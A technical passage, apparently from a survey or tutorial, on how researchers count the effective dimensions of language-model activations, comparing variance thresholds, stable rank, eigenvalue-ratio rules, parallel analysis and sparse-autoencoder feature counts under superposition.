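Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, found that one component satisfies the variance threshold for activations inside the feed-forward block of layer 2 in Qwen2.5-3B. But even with 10% of the components, or about 1,100, the average cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction is only 0.73, so for a typical token the reconstruction points in a noticeably different direction from the original.

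### Sample size, text and normalisation

A small sample limits how many components a variance threshold can count. Components are sorted by variance in descending order, so the first half of them always hold at least half the variance, the first 90% at least 90%, and so on. A sample of 100 activations has at most 99 components, so a 90% threshold can never count more than 90. This limit applies even if the model spreads its activations evenly over 4,096 dimensions, where the correct count would be 3,687.

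In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much two soft counts, effective rank and participation ratio, depend on the data. They used eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Effective rank generally rose with text length, while participation ratio rose in some models and fell in others. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same across three text collections and several sample sizes, but the researchers advise comparing absolute values only under one fixed protocol. They didn't test threshold counts, though the same advice should apply.

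More varied text can also raise the count. In the earlier example of two pooled texts, each text alone needs two components to reach 90% of the variance, but the pooled data (with shares of about 55%, 30% and 15%) need three.

Normalisation can have a much bigger effect. When Wang rescaled the activations in Qwen3-0.6B to equal length, PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.5% to under 6%. A 95% threshold would give a count of 1 before rescaling and at least 16 after, because 15 components with under 6% each add up to less than 90%. Judging by the effective rank, the actual count after rescaling is far higher than 16.

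### Numerical cutoffs and stable rank

Instead of summing shares, some researchers count the values in a spectrum that exceed a fixed cutoff. This is the usual way to compute the rank of a matrix on a computer, because rounding errors leave few values exactly zero. The count can be sensitive to the cutoff. In one example from *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the rank was 269 with a cutoff of $10^{-4}$ and 299 with $10^{-5}$.

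That spectrum comes from gradients, not from activations. The gradient describes how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss. The paper uses it to predict whether a model knows enough to answer a question. It takes the gradient for the last matrix of a feed-forward block, expresses it in terms of the activations that enter this matrix, and computes the singular values of the resulting covariance matrix. The 269 and 299 therefore don't measure how many dimensions the activations occupy, but an activation spectrum with a long tail of small values would have the same problem.

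A fixed cutoff also depends on the units. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies every variance by 100 and lifts more of them over the cutoff, but each component's share of the total variance stays the same. A variance threshold is based on these shares, so the units don't affect it. It would normally exclude the 30 disputed values as well, since they add up to less than 0.003.

Their remedy is the stable rank, which needs no cutoff. For a list of variances it is

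$$\text{stable rank} = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_1} .$$

They also use a version with squared values. Small values add almost nothing to the sum, so including them makes little difference. In the 6-3-1 example, the stable rank is $10/6 \approx 1.67$.

For PCA, stable rank equals 1 divided by PC1's share of the variance. It changes smoothly, rising from 1.03 to 1.06 when PC1's share drops from 97% to 94% in the example above, where the 95% count jumped from 1 to 168. Stable rank therefore solves the problem of the tail, but the dominant component is as much of a problem as before, since removing PC1 raises stable rank from 1.03 to 1,000.

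Wang and colleagues also had to account for input length, because longer questions produce more activations, which allows a higher rank. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank of the hidden activations had a correlation of 0.59 with input length. They divided the gradient's stable rank by that of the hidden activations, and this ratio had a correlation of only 0.18 with input length.

### Feed-forward layers in 58 models

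Kim made the largest comparison of such counts, covering 58 open models from 14 families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. A feed-forward block expands the residual-stream vector into a longer one, and almost every model uses the same expanded width at all of its layers (11,008 in Qwen2.5-3B). Kim wanted to know whether every layer needs the full width.

The method runs about 100,000 tokens of text through a model and records the expanded vectors just before the block's last matrix. PCA on the centred vectors gives the components. The count for a layer is the smallest number of components needed to reconstruct the vectors with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals. Kim estimates this count by measuring the similarity with the number of components set to 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the width, then interpolating.

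The rule uses cosine because the model normalises the residual stream before each block reads it, which keeps a vector's direction and discards most of its length. The rule is still closely related to a variance threshold. If we ignore the mean, the cosine between a vector and its projection is the square root of the fraction of squared length that the projection keeps, so a cosine of 0.99 means keeping 98% of the squared length. But the cosine rule gives every token equal weight in the average, while a few very long vectors can decide the outcome of a variance threshold.

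The result still depends heavily on the cutoff. In Qwen2.5-3B, the counts for all layers add up to 61.3% of the total width with a cosine cutoff of 0.99, and to 42.9% with a cutoff of 0.97.

In 76% of the models, the average count, as a share of the width, was higher in the middle third of the layers than in the first and last thirds. The exceptions were mostly models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and families with similar counts at every layer, such as OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B with random weights had an average count of about 91% of the width and no peak in the middle, so the pattern comes from training.

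This result is compatible with what Chakraborty and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. In all eight of their models, including an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, effective rank and participation ratio were lowest in the middle layers. Chakraborty and colleagues measured hidden states with variance-based counts, which a few massive activations can push close to one dimension, whereas Kim measured activations inside the feed-forward blocks and gave every token the same weight. The middle of a network can therefore be its narrowest or its widest part, depending on which vectors we measure and which counting rule we use.

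Kim ran several checks on the middle-heavy profile:

- **Text.** On Qwen3-8B, five English text collections and one Chinese one gave very similar profiles, with correlations between layers' counts of at least 0.94 for every pair.
- **Location.** The output of the feed-forward block also had a middle-heavy profile in all six models tested. In five of them it correlated with the original profile at 0.70 to 0.95.
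- **Later training.** Instruction tuning and further training on code or maths changed the spread of the counts across layers by at most 10%. Distillation into a Llama 3.1 8B model reduced it by 26%.

Kim concludes that the count reflects the structure of the weights and not the choice of text. This seems right for the shape of the profile but too strong for the count. Correlations don't change when the count shifts equally at all layers, and the Chinese text raised the average count by 6.4% of the width.

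### Testing the counts by distillation

If the counts show where a model needs its width, they should be a good guide to where to cut it. Kim tested this with distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. Each teacher had three students with the same total feed-forward width. The first student's layer widths equaled the measured counts, and the second had the same width at every layer. The third inverted the measured profile, so a layer with a count well above the average got a width equally far below it. Without this third student, a win for the first might only show that any uneven allocation helps.

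All students started with the weights of the teacher's most active units in each layer and trained on about 1.6 billion tokens. The table gives their average scores on five benchmarks.

| Teacher | Spread of counts | Measured widths | Uniform | Inverted | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 62.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.188 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
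| Gemma-3-4B | 0.124 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.105 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 67.4 |

The order was the same for all four teachers, and the gaps were larger where the counts varied more between layers. For LLaMA-3-8B, the advantage over uniform widths was about half a point, but it was positive in all three training runs. With three teachers of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, all gaps were below 0.6 points, and Kim doesn't claim an effect.

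Two further controls make the result more convincing. On Qwen3-8B, the uniform student was ahead before training (51.5 against 49.9) but fell behind within 1,000 steps, so the later advantage of the measured widths didn't come from a better starting point. On LLaMA-3-8B, the student scored 61.7 with LLaMA's own profile, 60.9 with uniform widths, and 60.5 when Kim gave it the more strongly middle-heavy profile of Qwen3-8B. These were single runs, but they suggest that the model's own counts matter, not just a wide middle.

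Kim also compared the cosine rule with an ordinary variance threshold, set at about 98% to give the same total width. On Qwen2.5-3B the two did equally well, even though the variance threshold cut layer 2 to the minimum. On Gemma-3-4B, where one direction dominates layers 10 and 11, the variance threshold kept 2,176 and 128 of their 10,240 units, compared with 8,064 and 8,448 under the cosine rule. The student built with the variance threshold scored 52.6, below even the uniform student. So acting on a count that drops from 950 to 1 can do measurable harm, at least in some layers.

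The experiment supports the counts as a guide to which layers need more width than others, but it is much weaker evidence for the absolute numbers. This is because the students keep individual units, not principal components, and the Qwen2.5-3B student with exactly the measured widths still scored 6.4 points below its teacher after this fairly short training.

### Components and concepts

The number of components can differ from the number of skills or concepts, even when researchers interpret each component individually. Kang and colleagues treat each component as two skills, one at each end, so their ten components give twenty skills. In Llama 3 8B, for example, PC1 has symbolic calculus at one end and conceptual reasoning about discrete maths at the other.

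The number of concepts can also differ greatly from the number of components for geometric reasons. If a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle, their activations span two dimensions, and a 95% threshold counts two components. We could call this twelve concepts or one, but it is not obviously two. More generally, principal components must be orthogonal, while a model can represent several concepts along directions that aren't.

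The variance a concept contributes also depends on how often it occurs in the sample. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, so that a typical one lies about 10 units from the mean. A concept that appears at one token in 1,000 and moves the activation by 10 units contributes a variance of about 0.1, or 0.1% of the total. A 99% threshold could easily discard its direction. If the researcher collected text in which the concept appears at every second token, the same shift would contribute a variance of 25, and the same threshold would have to keep most of it.

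## What do ratios of consecutive singular values show?

A researcher can count components by looking for a sudden drop in the singular values instead of adding up variance shares. If a few components are stronger than the noise, and the noise is about equal in every direction, the singular values should fall sharply after the last strong component. The ratio of each singular value to the next measures how sharp each drop is. The rules for turning these ratios into a count come from statistics, econometrics and psychology, and they rest on assumptions that activations often violate.

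### From the scree plot to a ratio

The oldest version is the scree plot, a graphical method Cattell proposed in 1966. The researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and picks the point where the steep part ends. *Robust high dimensional factor models with applications to statistical machine learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists the scree plot among the classical methods. *Factor modeling for high-dimensional time series* (Lam and Yao, 2012) calls it an eyeball test and describes the paper's own ratio rule as an enhanced version of it.

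The reason to expect a drop comes from the factor model, which treats each data vector $x$ as a mixture of a few hidden factors plus noise:

$$x = \mu + Bf + u .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $f$ holds $K$ uncorrelated factors, each with variance 1. The columns of $B$ are the directions in which the factors move the data, and $u$ is noise unrelated to the factors. The covariance matrix is then

$$C = BB^{\top} + C_u ,$$

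where $C_u$ is the covariance of the noise. The first term has only $K$ non-zero eigenvalues. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, it raises all the eigenvalues by that amount. Three factors that contribute variances of 8, 7 and 6 along orthogonal directions, plus noise of variance 1, give eigenvalues of 9, 8 and 7 followed by 1s.

The eigenvalue-ratio estimator returns the position of the largest ratio:

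$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{1 \leq i \leq k_{\max}} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_{i+1}} .$$

Lam and Yao proposed this estimator, and Ahn and Horenstein (2013) proposed it independently in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*. In the example, the ratios are 1.125, 1.14, 7 and 1. The third is the largest, so $\hat{k} = 3$.

The rule needs the upper limit $k_{\max}$ because the smallest eigenvalues of a sample can be practically zero, and dividing by them gives enormous ratios. Lam and Yao suggest setting it to half the number of dimensions, which is too high for many activation studies. A thousand statements run through Llama 3.1 8B give at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues, well short of 2,048, half the model's hidden dimensions, so rounding error would determine the largest ratio. The rule as written also always returns at least one component, even for pure noise.

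A singular-value ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an eigenvalue ratio of 2.25, because eigenvalues are proportional to squared singular values. Squaring doesn't change which ratio is largest, so $\hat{k}$ is the same for both lists. But it can change which ratios exceed a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 2, this ratio counts as a gap in the eigenvalues but not in the singular values.

### A dominant component, and a spectrum with no gap

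Suppose the same data also vary along one more direction, with a variance of 1,000. The spectrum becomes 1,000, 9, 8, 7 and then 1s. The first ratio is now 111, and the ratio of 7 is the fourth. The estimator returns 1, although the three weaker factors are as far above the noise as before.

The middle layers of many language models have this kind of spectrum because of massive activations. From Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia-160M, the ratio of PC1's variance to PC2's is 1.1 at the embeddings, about 130 after layer 5, and 2.7 after the final normalisation. The estimator would almost certainly return 1 after layer 5.

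The estimator also returns 1 when there is no gap at all. In a power-law spectrum with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ratios are 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on, so the first is the largest. This holds for every power law. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 0$, then

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_{k+1}} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\Big)^{\alpha},$$

which is always largest at $k = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 4,096 dimensions, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance and a 90% threshold keeps 1,683 components.

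The size of the largest ratio helps a little in identifying a real gap, since a ratio of 2 is much weaker evidence than a ratio of 111. But a steeper power law with $\alpha = 3$ has a first ratio of 8, which is larger than the ratio of 7 at the real gap in the first example. The ratios that follow are more informative. They drop to about 1 immediately after a real gap above even noise, but in the steep power law they fall gradually, from 8 to 3.4, 2.4 and 2.0. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only $\hat{k}$.

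### Other ways to locate the drop

Several other rules use the same eigenvalues but handle a dominant component differently. Onatski (2010), in *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues*, uses differences. His rule returns the last position at which the drop reaches some threshold $\delta$:

$$\hat{k} = \max\{\, i \leq k_{\max} : \lambda_i - \lambda_{i+1} \geq \delta \,\}.$$

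The rule is justified because, as the data set grows, the largest noise eigenvalues cluster around a single value and the differences between them shrink towards zero, while the factor eigenvalues grow without limit. With the 1,000 included, the differences are 991, 1, 1, 6 and 0. Any $\delta$ up to 6 gives the correct answer of four components, because the rule uses the last big drop rather than the largest one.

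Like any fixed cutoff on variances, the threshold has to suit the scale of the data. Onatski also gives a way to estimate it from the eigenvalues. Differences between singular values are not the same as differences between eigenvalues, so with this method the count can change depending on which are used.

In an earlier paper, Onatski (2009), in *Testing Hypotheses About the Number of Factors in Large Factor Models*, developed a formal test. The null hypothesis is that there are $k_0$ factors, and the alternative is that there are more, up to some maximum $k_1$. The statistic compares each drop with the next one:

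$$\max_{k_0 < i \leq k_1} \frac{\lambda_i - \lambda_{i+1}}{\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_{i+2}} .$$

Unlike the ratio estimator, a test can measure how unlikely a drop would be by chance. Onatski designed this one for time series and used eigenvalues of a spectral density matrix, which describes how the variables move together at a given frequency. Fan, Guo and Zheng (2019), in *Estimating Number of Factors by Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding*, write the same formula with covariance eigenvalues and also use the position of its maximum to estimate the number of factors. On the 1, 1/2, 1/3 spectrum, the formula gives 3, 2, 1.67 and so on. The first value is the largest, so this estimator also picks one component.

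Ahn and Horenstein's growth ratio compares proportional falls in the variance that remains. If $V_i$ is the sum of all eigenvalues after the $i$-th, it picks the $i$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\ln(V_{i-1}/V_i)}{\ln(V_i/V_{i+1})} .$$

This reduces a dominant component's lead but doesn't remove it. With 97 noise directions, the growth ratio is about 29 for the 1,000 and 6.7 at the gap after the 7.

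Li, Wang and Yao (2014), in *Identifying the number of factors from singular values*, also use the ratios but don't look for the largest one. They count the components that come before the ratios settle within a small, chosen margin of 1. Like Onatski's differences, this method gives four components when the 1,000 is present.

The table compares these rules on the three spectra. The first spectrum has 97 noise directions, the second adds the direction with variance 1,000, and the third has 4,096 dimensions. The margin rule divides the smaller value by the larger, so a 5% margin means a ratio above 0.95.

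| Rule | 9, 8, 7, then 1s | With 1,000 added | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest growth ratio | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Last difference of at least 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Last difference of at least 0.01 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Ratios within 5% of 1 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Ratios within 1% of 1 | 3 | 4 | 99 |
| 90% variance threshold | 88 | 2 | 1,683 |

When a spectrum has a real gap, the difference and margin rules give the same count for either setting. On the power law, the count depends on the setting because no count is correct. Trying several settings is therefore an easy way to check whether a spectrum has a gap. The variance threshold gives 88 for the first spectrum because reaching 90% requires including most of the noise directions.

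### When the ratio estimator is consistent

An estimator is consistent if its probability of giving the right answer approaches 1 as the data grow, here in both sample size $n$ and number of variables $p$. Ahn and Horenstein rely on the factor eigenvalues growing without bound as $p$ grows, while the noise eigenvalues stay bounded. The ratio of the last factor eigenvalue to the first noise eigenvalue then also grows without bound.

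The 2018 survey by Fan and colleagues gives a condition under which this happens, which econometricians call pervasiveness. Each factor has to affect a share of the variables that doesn't shrink towards zero as $p$ grows, so that its eigenvalue grows in proportion to $p$. The largest noise eigenvalue also has to stay bounded. If the weakest factor is much smaller than the noise, no method can count the factors reliably.

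The ratios at all other positions also have to stay bounded, or one of them could overtake the ratio at the true count. The factors therefore need comparable strengths. Lam and Yao assume that the strengths of all the factors grow at the same rate, and prove that the ratio at the true count then grows without limit. They could not prove how the ratios behave further down the spectrum, but they conjecture that the ratios approach 1 some way past the last factor.

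Their proof also concerns a different matrix from the one in PCA. It uses the covariances between a time series and the same series a few steps later. Memoryless noise contributes nothing to these lagged covariances, so its true eigenvalues are exactly zero. PCA on activations ignores token order and uses the ordinary covariance matrix, to which noise always contributes. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, consider memoryless noise unlikely in practice, even for economic data.

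Lam and Yao's simulations show how much data the estimator needs under these favourable assumptions. They simulated time series with three factors, 200 times for each combination of sample size $n$ and number of variables $p$. The ranges below cover four values of $p$, from $0.2n$ to $1.2n$. The variance contributed by a strong factor grows in proportion to $p$, while that of a weak factor grows only with the square root of $p$.

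| Sample size | Correct count, strong factors | Correct count, weak factors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17–59% | 6–9% |
| 100 | 68–82% | 16–29% |
| 200 | 94–99% | 27–49% |
| 400 | 99.5–100% | 57–82% |
| 800 | 100% | 92–98% |

For strong factors, adding variables at the same sample size made the estimated number of factors more accurate, because each new variable carries more information about the factors. For weak factors, it often didn't. In a separate simulation with one strong factor, the errors in the eigenvalues grew with the size of the dataset, but the ratio estimator still gave the right number of factors in every run, which suggests that ratios can be useful even when the eigenvalues are badly off.

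Factors of unequal strength are a bigger problem. When Lam and Yao simulated two strong factors and one weak one, the estimator usually found only the two strong ones. The second-sharpest drop tended to come after the third factor, so the spectrum still contained evidence of the weak factor. They recommend removing the strong factors from the data and running the estimator again on what remains. On the spectrum with the 1,000, the second run would find the other three. But Li and colleagues point out that two rounds only find the two strongest groups, and a researcher doesn't know in advance how many groups there are. Their own margin rule avoids this problem but assumes that the noise is independent across variables and has the same variance in each.

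Noise can also create a false factor when its variance differs between variables. Suppose the data have the three factors from the first example, and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate except one, where it is 7. If the factors don't involve that coordinate, the spectrum is 9, 8, 7, 7 and then 1s, and the largest ratio comes after the fourth value. Fan, Guo and Zheng prove for a similar case that the ratio, the growth ratio and both of Onatski's rules overcount with probability approaching 1. This is an error under their definition, which requires a common factor to affect at least two variables, but someone who only wants to know how many directions have high variance would be right to count the noisy coordinate.

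Their remedy is to rescale every coordinate to variance 1, correct the eigenvalues for bias, and count those above a cutoff that depends on $p/n$. On activations, this rescaling would also change the components. The spectrum would then depend on which coordinates the model uses, whereas an ordinary PCA spectrum does not.

Sampling also makes gaps harder to see. A synthetic data set in the survey by Fan and colleagues has 1,000 samples, 400 variables and two factors. Each factor has a variance of about 125 including noise, and the noise alone has a variance of 25, so the true ratio is 5. In a sample of this size, the noise eigenvalues spread out so much that the expected ratio is only about 2. Barigozzi and Hallin report that real economic data often has no significant gap and that popular estimators tend to overcount the factors. They attribute this to factors that affect only some of the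 variables and to noise that is moderately correlated between variables.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis compares the spectrum with one from random data, so it doesn't need a visible gap. Horn introduced it in Psychometrika in 1965, and slides from the journal describe the procedure. A researcher generates random data sets with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one, computes the eigenvalues of each, and averages them by rank. This gives an expected value for the largest eigenvalue, the second largest, and so on. The researcher then keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed these averages.

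A common variant uses shuffled copies of the real data. For activations, this means shuffling each column of the data matrix separately, so that the values of one coordinate move to different tokens independently of the other coordinates. This preserves each coordinate's mean, variance and extreme values but destroys the correlations between coordinates.

Parallel analysis works well on the first spectrum. The total variance is 121 over 100 dimensions. If the factors are spread so that every coordinate has the same variance, and the sample is large enough, the eigenvalues of the shuffled data are all about 1.21. Only the eigenvalues 9, 8 and 7 exceed this, so parallel analysis keeps three components. On the power law in 4,096 dimensions, also with equal variance in every coordinate, it keeps about 460. These are the directions with more variance than average, and the cutoff doesn't imply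 that the spectrum changes there.

But the result depends on the coordinates. If the three factors lie exactly along three of the axes, the columns are already uncorrelated, and shuffling leaves the spectrum essentially unchanged. No component then clearly exceeds its shuffled counterpart, even though the PCA spectrum is still 9, 8, 7 and then 1s. Parallel analysis on shuffled data therefore tests whether coordinates vary together. A direction made up of a single high-variance coordinate fails this test, for much the same reason that Fan, Guo and Zheng wouldn't count it as a common factor.

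Massive activations can interfere here too. Suppose the direction with variance 1,000 is spread equally over two coordinates that always rise and fall together. Shuffling makes the two coordinates independent, so they produce two eigenvalues of about 500. PC1 passes because its eigenvalue of 1,000 exceeds the shuffled 500, but PC2 has an eigenvalue of only 9 and fails, so the count stops at one. To recover the other three components, the researcher would have to exclude the long vectors before shuffling.

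Shuffling also destroys the resemblance between tokens from the same text. Delisle and Tan, for example, computed their components from 50,000 activations, which could have come from as few as 391 passages of 128 tokens. Tokens in one passage share a topic and style, so the real data contain fewer independent observations than the shuffled copies. The shuffled eigenvalues then vary too little by chance, and parallel analysis can keep too many components. Shuffling whole passages as blocks, separately for each coordinate, would preserve some of this resemblance.

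### Ratios on language-model activations

Researchers have borrowed ratio rules for use on language models but have rarely validated them there. There seems to be no published test of whether the ratio estimator recovers a known number of components from a model's activations. Chang and colleagues chose 128 components from a cumulative curve, which is similar to using a scree plot, but this did not test the ratio estimator.

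There are good reasons to doubt that the guarantees carry over to activations. Barigozzi and Hallin stress that PCA can decompose any data with finite variances, while a factor model relies on assumptions about the data that may be false and that the researcher should check. Activations have no obvious noise term. With the usual settings, a model computes the same vector each time it processes the same text, so the tail of the spectrum consists of other things the model computes, and there is no reason for these to have equal variance in every direction. A model's width is also fixed, so researchers can't add coordinates to see which eigenvalues grow. A wider model from the same family is a different model with different training.

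The assumption that all concepts are equally strong is perhaps the least plausible, since rare concepts tend to contribute much less variance than common ones. Suppose three unrelated concepts each move the activation by 10 units along orthogonal directions. One occurs at one token in 2, another at one in 20 and the third at one in 2,000, so they contribute variances of 25, 4.75 and 0.05. With noise of variance 0.01 in every direction, the ratios of consecutive variances are 5.3, 79 and 6. The estimator therefore returns 2 and misses the third concept, although the variance along its direction is six times that of the noise. If each concept occurred at one token in 2 in the sample, the estimator would return 3 for the same model.

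One could test an estimator directly by adding artificial directions of known variance to real activations and checking whether the count rises by the number added. The ratio estimator would probably fail this test in the middle layers of Pythia-160M. Even with five new directions as strong as PC2, PC1 would still be about 130 times larger than the next component, so the estimator would still return 1.

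## What can be inferred from a flat spectrum?

When a spectrum has no gap, ratio rules give no meaningful cutoff, and people sometimes treat the flatness itself as a result. Some conclude that the model uses all of its dimensions, others that the activations have no real components and are close to noise. "Flat" can mean that the eigenvalues are nearly equal or that they decline smoothly without a clear drop. Equal eigenvalues are the stronger condition, so most of the examples below use them.

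A general reason to distrust both conclusions is that whitening can flatten the spectrum of almost any set of activations without losing information. Whitening divides each principal component's coordinate by its standard deviation, so every component then has variance 1. As long as no variance was zero, multiplying by the same standard deviations recovers the original activations exactly.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B activations after a regularised form of whitening, which makes the spectrum much flatter. These SAEs left 39% less variance unexplained outside PC1 than standard SAEs did, which suggests that a flatter spectrum does not mean less structure.

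### More features than dimensions

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that has a value for each token. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

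A smaller case, three features in a plane, is enough to show what superposition does to a spectrum. Place three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \Big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big), \qquad w_3 = \Big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

Each feature $f_i$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, so its variance is $v = q(1-q)$. The activation is $h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$. Because the features are independent, their contributions to the covariance matrix add up:

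$$C = v\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i w_i^{\top} = v\begin{pmatrix} 1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 & 0 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4} + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4} \\ 0 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4} + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4} & 0 + \tfrac34 + \tfrac34 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac32\, v\, I .$$

With $q = 0.1$, both eigenvalues are 0.135. Zero-mean Gaussian noise with variance 0.135 in every direction has the same covariance matrix, and the same mean because the three feature directions sum to zero. PCA returns two perpendicular axes in both cases, each with 50% of the variance, and neither axis has any special relation to the three features.

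The two clouds have very different shapes, though. In the feature cloud, 73% of the activations lie exactly at the origin, 8.1% lie at the tip of each of the three directions, and 0.9% lie at each of the three opposite points, where two features are active at once. The Gaussian cloud is smooth and round.

A network can also read the features back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows how this works when only one feature is active. Projecting the activation onto that feature's direction gives its value $t$. Projecting onto either of the other two directions gives $-t/2$, which the ReLU sets to zero. The scheme fails when all three features are equally active, because the activation is then zero, the same as when no feature is active. In the example, this happens for one token in a thousand.

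The same calculation works for $m$ features in $d$ dimensions. If $W$ is the matrix with the feature directions as columns, then $C = vWW^{\top}$. The eigenvalues sum to $mv$, and if they are all equal, each is $mv/d$. With 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, every eigenvalue is then $4v$. But 4,096 orthogonal features with variance $4v$ each would produce the same spectrum, so the spectrum doesn't determine the number of features.

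Equal eigenvalues are in fact what we'd expect from features that a model has packed as efficiently as possible. Overlap between directions causes interference, and the survey by Shi and colleagues gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{m(m-d)}{d} .$$

The sum of all squared inner products, including each direction with itself, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $WW^{\top}$. These $d$ eigenvalues add up to $m$, so their squares have the smallest sum when each one is $m/d$. That minimum is $m^2/d$, and subtracting the $m$ self-products gives the bound. The three directions at 120° reach this bound, since their six ordered pairs each have a squared inner product of 1/4, which adds up to 1.5.

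Linear probes can miss such features too. When $m$ features share $d$ dimensions and the spectrum is exactly flat, the best linear readout explains a share $d/m$ of each feature's variance. That share is two thirds in the triangle and a quarter with 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions. In the survey's example of two features at opposite ends of a single axis, a linear readout explains half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains $1 - q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that a given feature is active, or about 99% when each is active at one token in a hundred.

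### What the covariance matrix leaves out

PCA can't tell the triangle from noise because it only uses averages of products of two coordinates. Averages of three coordinates are enough to tell them apart. Take a direction $u$ at an angle $\theta$ from $w_1$ and average the cube of the activation's coordinate along it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot h)^3\big] = v(1-2q)\sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos^3(\theta - \theta_i) = \tfrac34\, v(1-2q)\cos 3\theta ,$$

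where $\theta_i$ is the angle of feature $i$. For rare features, this third moment is largest at 0°, 120° and 240°, which are exactly the three feature directions. For the Gaussian cloud it is zero at every angle.

The method works because the features are sparse. Dividing the third moment by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness, a measure of asymmetry that doesn't depend on scale. Along a feature direction, the skewness is 1.09 when $q = 0.1$ and about 4 when $q = 0.01$, but it falls to zero when each feature is active half the time. Rare features place a few activations far from the rest along the feature directions, which makes those directions identifiable.

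Sparsity also helps recover the feature values once the directions are known. Elhage and colleagues connect superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, which is often possible if most entries are zero. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for methods that search for a sparse solution, while a single linear map needs closer to $k^2$.

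In a language model the directions are unknown, so an SAE has to learn them. Delisle and Tan compared three ways of reconstructing the variance outside PC1. Fixed PCA uses the next 64 principal components for every token. Adaptive PCA uses, for each token, the 64 components with the largest squared coordinates. The SAE uses up to 64 of its learned directions per token. The table gives the share of the variance outside PC1 that each method leaves unexplained.

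| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing components separately for each token reduces the error by 11 percentage points, and replacing the principal components with an SAE's learned directions reduces it by another 34. The real gap may be larger, because the SAE has to reconstruct PC1 with its 64 coefficients, while the PCA methods get PC1 in addition to theirs. When Delisle and Tan also handled PC1 separately for the SAE, its error in Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 31.6% to 21.2%.

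These activations clearly contain structure that a list of variances doesn't capture, but their spectrum outside PC1 isn't flat. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixed PCA explains 31% of the variance outside PC1 with 64 of 4,095 components, compared with 1.6% if the spectrum were flat. Part of the SAE's lead also comes from having more directions to choose from, which would help a little even on pure noise. A good control would be to train the same SAE on Gaussian noise with the activations' covariance matrix.

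A low reconstruction error also doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

With that caveat, SAEs can be used to count features where the spectrum can't. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that effective rank and participation ratio count significant dimensions and don't directly measure how many features share them. They instead apply the entropy formula to each SAE feature's share of the total activation. In the triangle, effective rank and participation ratio are both 2, while their count would be 3 if the SAE found the right directions. In toy models with known features, the SAE-based measure had a correlation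 of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. This check isn't possible in a language model, because nobody knows the true number of features.

### Directions inside a flat stretch

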